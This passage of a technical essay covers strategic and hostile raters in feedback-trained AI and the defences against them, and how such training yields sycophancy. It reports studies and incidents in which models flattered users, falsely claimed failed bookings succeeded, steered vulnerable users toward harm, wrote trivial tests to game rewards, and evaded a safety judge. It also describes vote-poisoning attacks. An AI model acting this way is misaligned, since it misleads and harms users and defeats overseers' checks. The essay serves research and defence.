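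A single rater can do much more damage than that. Suppose ten raters each get a benefit of 1 from A and 0 from B, while an eleventh gets 0 from A and 0.01 from B. B also has a feature nobody cares about, such as a blue border. The eleventh rater answers every comparison as if the border were worth slightly more than 10, the total benefit the others get from A. The method adds up the apparent preferences and picks B, so the group's total benefit drops from 10 to 0.01. Collecting more comparisons from the other ten doesn't help, because the method's estimates of their preferences are already exact. In the worst case, only the size of the rewards limits the damage.

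Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any strategyproof method, meaning one in which no rater can gain by misreporting, will in some cases deliver at most 1/k of the benefit of the best policy, where k is the number of raters. The proof rests on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under that theorem, if a strategyproof voting rule chooses among three or more options, one voter must decide every outcome. When that voter's favourite is useless to everybody else, only one of the k voters benefits.

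They therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof:

1. Estimate separately how much each rater values each feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median across raters instead of the average.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable values within those margins.

If five raters value a feature at −1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2, the median is 0.5 and the average is 0.54. If the last rater claims 20 instead of 2, the median stays at 0.5, but the average rises to 4.14.

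What a rater can gain by lying then shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. The policy's shortfall from the best one is of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

ignoring some factors. The k in the second term is part of the price, and it remains even if all the raters want the same thing. With 100 raters and ten features, that term falls to 0.1 only after each rater has made about ten million comparisons. The method also assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. That is doubtful for text, where more detail usually means more length.

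Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, remove the gain from exaggeration more simply. They reduce each person's report to a vote for one of two options on each question the system will face, so strong and weak preferences count the same. They also consider picking one participant at random and following that person's preferences. Both rules are strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting, under assumptions that leave out the problem of estimating preferences from limited data. But equal votes also ignore real differences in need. In the college example, the majority with no use for the grant would outvote the students who depend on it.

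### Rewarding accuracy

Some ratings can be checked later. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask each rater for the probability that one reply is better than another, then wait to see which one customers actually prefer. After each batch, a rater's weight changes to

$$w \leftarrow w\,(1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error})$$

Raters in this model want as much weight as they can get, and because weight is based on squared error, they do best by reporting their true beliefs. A rater who believes a reply has a 70% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

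With five raters and 100 batches, the recommended α is about 0.12. A rater with an average error of 0.1 then ends up with about forty times the weight of one with an error of 0.4. The scheme's regret, measured against always following the best single rater, grows as √T. Plain averaging's regret can grow as T because it never gives more accurate raters more weight. Hao and Duan's experiments used randomly generated preferences, so they confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about real people.

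The median fails here as well, although it was the remedy in Kleine Buening and colleagues' study, where raters want a policy that suits them. Hao and Duan's raters instead want the system to use their reports, so under a median rule they all converge on the same arbitrary answer. Whether a scheme gives raters a reason to be honest therefore depends on what they want, which a designer usually has to guess.

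### What carries over to yes/no ratings

The results on strategic raters concern feedback given as comparisons, probabilities or full statements of preference. None of them covers thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but some of the lessons still apply.

Raters can't make one thumbs-down stronger than another, but they can exaggerate by rating more often. Limiting how many ratings each person contributes therefore provides some of the protection that the median method would. Most services can't use the median method itself, because it needs a good estimate of each person's preferences and a typical customer rates only once.

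A limit on presses doesn't remove the incentive in the opening example. Each of the ten customers voted only once on A, and a thumbs-down on A helped B even though they were content with both. If the page had shown them both replies and asked which was better, they would have had no reason to lie. But their answers wouldn't have shown whether either reply was any good.

The impossibility result also applies to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose a rule for choosing among three or more replies gave every rater one best way to rate, whatever the others did. It would amount to a voting rule that nobody could manipulate, and by the theorem, such a rule leaves the decision to one person.

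Weighting raters by accuracy transfers most easily. With thumbs, the average squared error is the share of wrong presses, and a rater who thinks a reply probably worked does best by pressing "good". The help page could check a rating against whether the customer managed to log in the next day. When ratings express taste, there is nothing to check them against. Even when ratings can be checked, an attacker could rate accurately for months to build up weight, then use it to steer what the system learns.

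### Votes that changed what a model tells everyone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in experiments that a person with only an ordinary user's access could use up and down votes to change what a language model trained on those votes told everyone, including on matters of fact. The attack worked with both KTO and DPO, and the model's general abilities barely changed. The experiments used small open models and simulated other users' ratings, so they don't show how well a large service's safeguards would hold up.

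This seems to conflict with the theory, in which a fixed number of false ratings matters less and less. Hillel and colleagues even cite research in which the success of an attack on training data depended on the number of bad examples, not their share. But regret adds up losses over all contexts, so an assistant can have low regret and still fail on a rare topic. If one message in 10,000 concerns two-step login, an assistant that always gives dangerous advice about it loses at most 100 thumbs-up per million customers. Such a narrow topic also gets few honest ratings to outvote the false ones. A designer therefore can't rely on the volume of ratings to dilute an attack, and needs protection for each sensitive topic.

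### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to limit the number of ratings per account, much as CerealBar limited each worker's games. If a service counts at most 20 ratings from any account, 50 hostile accounts can contribute at most 1,000, and the designer can use that total as C in the robust algorithms. The limit should apply to each topic as well as overall, since 20 ratings of one rare message may be enough to determine what the system learns about it. A cap works only to the extent that the service can stop one person from opening many accounts. It also discards honest ratings from the most active users.

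An influence check measures how much the policy depends on a particular account. The designer retrains without that account's ratings and compares the two policies, or estimates the difference with less computation. If removing five accounts would switch the favourite reply from A to B, somebody should read what those accounts rated. Attackers can keep each account's influence small by spreading their ratings over many accounts, so it helps to test groups of accounts that rate the same things at the same time. There is little theory to guide these checks. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) notes that the main robust algorithms for linear bandits treat all ratings as coming from one user and don't try to detect corrupted users as they learn.

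Influence checks can also flag honest minorities, such as the low-income students in the college example. A strategic rater who exaggerates only a little looks the same as an honest rater with slightly stronger views. An unusual pattern therefore justifies looking at outcomes but not deleting the ratings.

Paying raters more when the system succeeds can remove their motive to mislead it. A CerealBar leader who taught the follower bad habits, for example, would have earned smaller bonuses in later rounds. This works for a paid group that stays with the project, but it gives an outside attacker no reason to be honest.

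Delaying updates gives the designer time to look for manipulation and keeps an attacker from seeing at once whether an attempt is working. But the usual random audit is of little use against a targeted attack. If 50 of a million ratings are false, a sample of 200 has about a 1% chance of containing even one. Auditors should instead compare the old and new policies, find the contexts in which the answers changed most, and check the ratings behind those changes. Delaying updates also delays honest corrections, so a service may want a separate, faster way to withdraw a harmful reply.

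Before release, the new policy should also pass tests that raters can't influence, with answers that experts have fixed in advance. Hillel and colleagues' result shows why an overall score isn't enough. The tests have to cover the topics where a false answer would do the most harm, and they can still miss a topic that nobody thought of. The designer can also remove actions that are too dangerous to explore from the policy's options, and raters' votes can't bring them back.

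Some attacks will get through, so the designer should be able to undo them. If a system retrains from scratch on stored ratings, as CerealBar does, the designer can delete the hostile ratings and train again. If it instead carries its parameters over from round to round, deleting the ratings doesn't remove their effect, and the designer has to go back to a copy saved before the attack began. That requires knowing when the attack began, which is another reason to record the account and time of every rating.

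## Systems that learn to win approval without doing better

A contextual bandit raises the probability of whatever earns positive ratings, so it may learn to win approval without helping anyone, even if the designer removes every hostile rating. Every customer rated the help-page replies sincerely, but confident wording still put a worse reply ahead of a better one. Flattery can have the same effect.

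Suppose the help-page assistant now writes its own replies. A plain, correct fix gets a thumbs-up from 75% of customers. A vaguer fix with added praise solves fewer problems but gets a thumbs-up from 82%, so the system learns to choose it. When the system has only three fixed replies, the harm is limited to people's errors in rating those three. When it writes its own, it can try thousands of wordings, and those with the highest approval will tend to include the ones people overrate most.

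### How training amplifies flattery

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false or unwise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes it more common. They start from the usual objective, a reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If training reaches the exact optimum, the probability of each reply becomes

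$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where β is the size of the penalty. Suppose a share p of the reference policy's replies are flattering. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over those replies and m₀ the average over the rest. Training then changes the share of flattering replies by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Flattery therefore spreads whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. When the penalty is large, this means flattering replies have a higher average reward. When the penalty is small, the highest rewards dominate both m₁ and m₀, so a few flattering replies that people love can outweigh many they dislike.

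For example, suppose 10% of the reference policy's replies are flattering and all other replies get 60% approval. The table gives the share of flattering replies after training in two cases. In the first, every flattering reply gets 80% approval. In the second, nine in ten flattering replies get 50% approval and the rest get 100%, for an average of 55%.

| KL penalty β | Flattery always gets 80% | Flattery averages 55%, but some gets 100% |
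| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 9.6% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 39% |
| 0.02 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The penalty limits how far flattery spreads but doesn't make the reward favour honest replies. In the right-hand column, training with a large penalty even makes flattery slightly rarer, so a trial run at that setting would wrongly reassure the designer. If the reference policy almost never flatters, the factor p(1 − p) is small and training has little flattery to amplify.

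Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples produced more agreement on those questions and less on the others.

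They explain the bias for comparisons between replies, not for thumbs ratings. They conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, since that person may share the mistaken belief. If they are right, thumbs ratings on a chat service are an especially risky source of reward, because the person who asked is always the one who rates.

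### What ignoring the future prevents

A discount factor of zero removes the incentive to prolong a conversation for extra ratings, just as it removes positive circuits. Suppose a whole fix earns a thumbs-up 75% of the time and ends the conversation, while each third of it, sent separately, earns one 60% of the time. A learner that adds up future rewards sends the thirds, because their expected total is 1.8 rather than 0.75. A bandit learner counts only the immediate rating, so it sends the whole fix.

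In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) build a safety method on this property. They define *reward hacking* as earning a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want, and they distinguish hacks that fit in a single step from those that need several. Their method trains with a discount factor of zero and relies on an overseer to judge how useful each step will be later. This is close to a bandit whose rater considers the later effects of each action.

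In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded for valid tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with a discount factor of zero had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, because writing an easy test no longer brought it any reward at the next step.

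Farquhar and colleagues state that their method can't prevent flattery in a single reply, which needs no plan. The learner still gains by making the rater believe that the current action is good. Farquhar and colleagues also found that multi-step hacking can return if the overseer's approval depends on observed outcomes. Suhr and Artzi's propagation could have a similar effect in a chatbot. It gives earlier actions the reward of a later rating, so a message that makes the customer easier to please three messages later would also be rewarded for the thumbs-up.

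### Manipulation aimed at the users who reward it

How far can a learner go within one or two messages? Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the latest model talked to simulated users, other language models produced the users' ratings, and KTO trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. There were four settings:

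| Setting | Messages from the model | What the user brings | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | 2 | A request for a ticket, where the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | 2 | Doubt about trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users did it |
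| Politics | 1 | A question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and similar ones emerged in the larger Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters. The one-message settings were true contextual bandits because there were no later messages to account for. Exploratory runs that optimised over as many as ten messages were unstable and did not make the harm significantly worse.

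In the main runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful reply. That is plausible for a failed booking, which users can't see, but not for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most therapy users respond well to sound advice, and left a small group who gave positive ratings to harmful encouragement. The users' background descriptions hinted at which group they belonged to. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to encourage them and gave the rest appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

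A contextual bandit should be expected to learn targeting here, because the best policy picks the highest-rated action in every context. In the college example, the assistant used information about the user to give low-income students the reply they needed. It can use the same kind of information to find people who reward bad advice. Suppose sound advice gets 80% approval from 98% of users but only 30% from the vulnerable 2%, who would give encouragement 90% approval. Switching to encouragement for only that 2% raises overall approval from 79.0% to 80.2%, which would look like a modest improvement on a dashboard.

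The remedies the researchers tried helped less than they had hoped. They mixed conversations from standard safety datasets into each round, but harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these made up 75% of the training data. They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training, which often helped, though no version of the veto was clearly best. In the booking task, the veto stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather, which was much harder for the judge to recognise as steering. In the therapy and politics settings, the veto removed most of the obviously harmful examples, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones.

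Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the model much safer with the users it had learned to manipulate.

The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harmful replies, but the researchers chose how those users would rate. They acknowledge that their advice setting was unrealistic because users who tried something harmful always had a good experience. Some evidence does come from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. *Position* (2026) describes reports of people in delusional spirals whose assistants kept affirming their interpretation, and of relatives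 who said that ordinary supportive phrases had become part of the person's evidence for it. These reports show that such users exist, but not how many of them would press thumbs-up or how much their ratings would affect a large service's model.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, the company could see that the updated model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

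OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the GPT‑4o update, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and others involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained more simply that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

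Both accounts appeared within days, and the longer one calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither reports a training run without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that reward caused. The case still shows that a reward can seem harmless when tested alone but cause trouble when combined with others.

The checks before release had mostly looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. But such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and similar signals, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a model that won approval it didn't deserve would still do well. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the user data was positive.

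Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let some users try new models early. In its first statement, it said it would revise how it uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

### Hearts and goodbyes

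Meta's experience with heart reactions comes with more numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* compares three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much a predicted heart counted in training. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million messages per version, the results were:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
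| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts per 1,000 replies | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.28 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. One version answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. With the largest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye several messages in a row to a person who had not left. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

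The rest of the change was mainly in tone. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship. The predictor was poor at telling true replies from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. The warmer tone may also be harmful. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

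The designers had good reasons to trust hearts. Users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active a week or two later, and the predictor's scores had closely tracked the real rate of hearts. But the designers checked the scores on models they had not trained to win hearts. A cue such as "bye" can predict hearts accurately as long as it appears only in real farewells.

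Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, were more cautious with the company's social characters. They built predictors for five user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the person continued within ten minutes. They kept only the predictors of continuing and of thumbs-up, and used those only to help choose which of several generated replies to put in the training data. They call effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an "open research question", and list several ways for a model to exploit them:

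- Users seldom press thumbs-up on a clarifying question, but they do on the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over asking.
- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role play and image generation, so a predictor can score well by recognising the use.
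- A user who was already pleased may press thumbs-up on whatever comes next.

Nie and colleagues also found that a model could exploit a reward other than the thumbs predictors. Their twelfth version won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor according to a reward model on user conversations, but only 43.7% on internal ones. When they deployed it, active users engaged 2.9% less. Its replies also contained far more emojis. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

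A model's style can change during training for reasons other than the reward. In another test, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model being trained was copying earlier messages in the conversation.

### Weighing the remedies

Adding other rewards helps only if they measure what approval misses and carry enough weight. In the opening example, the vague, flattering reply gets 7 points more approval than the plain fix. If it solves 10 points fewer problems, a reward for solved problems will outweigh the extra approval when given more than 0.7 times the weight on approval. If it solves only 1 point fewer, that reward needs more than seven times the weight on approval, so small harms will often go uncorrected. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests counting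 hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. A goodbye could then earn credit when someone is leaving, but not in answer to a greeting.

A designer can also penalise agreement directly. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level before training:

$$\lambda = \max\!\Big(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

If flattery always gets 80% approval and other replies get 60%, a penalty of 0.2 on flattery exactly cancels its advantage. The researchers did not train a model with this penalty. To apply it, the designer needs a program that recognises agreement with a false belief, and the policy may learn kinds of agreement that the program misses.

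Limiting drift is easy and worth doing, but it mostly delays the problem. For example, choosing the best of four replies for the training data can at most quadruple the probability of any reply, but three rounds can multiply it by up to 64. The chatbot that learned to say goodbye did so even though its training combined repeated best-of-four selection with a KL penalty. A strict limit also prevents some of the real improvement that the ratings could have brought.

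Collecting ratings after the outcome is known deals with the cause more directly, if the outcome reveals the harm. The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on ratings given after the outcome produced a more truthful assistant, even on tests unrelated to shopping. But a user who has been persuaded of something false may be just as satisfied a month later. The warning from Farquhar and colleagues also applies, because a system rewarded for outcomes has an incentive to influence how those outcomes look. The safest measurements are therefore ones that the assistant can affect only by doing the task, such as whether the customer's next login works.

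Before training the policy, the designer can test for flattery by writing pairs of replies to messages that contain a mistake, one agreeing with the mistake and one correcting it, and seeing which the rating predictor scores higher. After training, testers can ask the new policy the same question with and without a hint of what the user believes, and compare the answers.

To find targeted manipulation, they also need to repeat the same request while changing only the user's background. They should use real contexts from the training data, since Williams and colleagues found that general tests missed behaviour that depended on such details. A random sample is a poor substitute for these tests, just as it is for tests of targeted attacks. If 2% of users get harmful advice, 200 conversations will contain about four examples, which a reviewer could easily dismiss as isolated mistakes.
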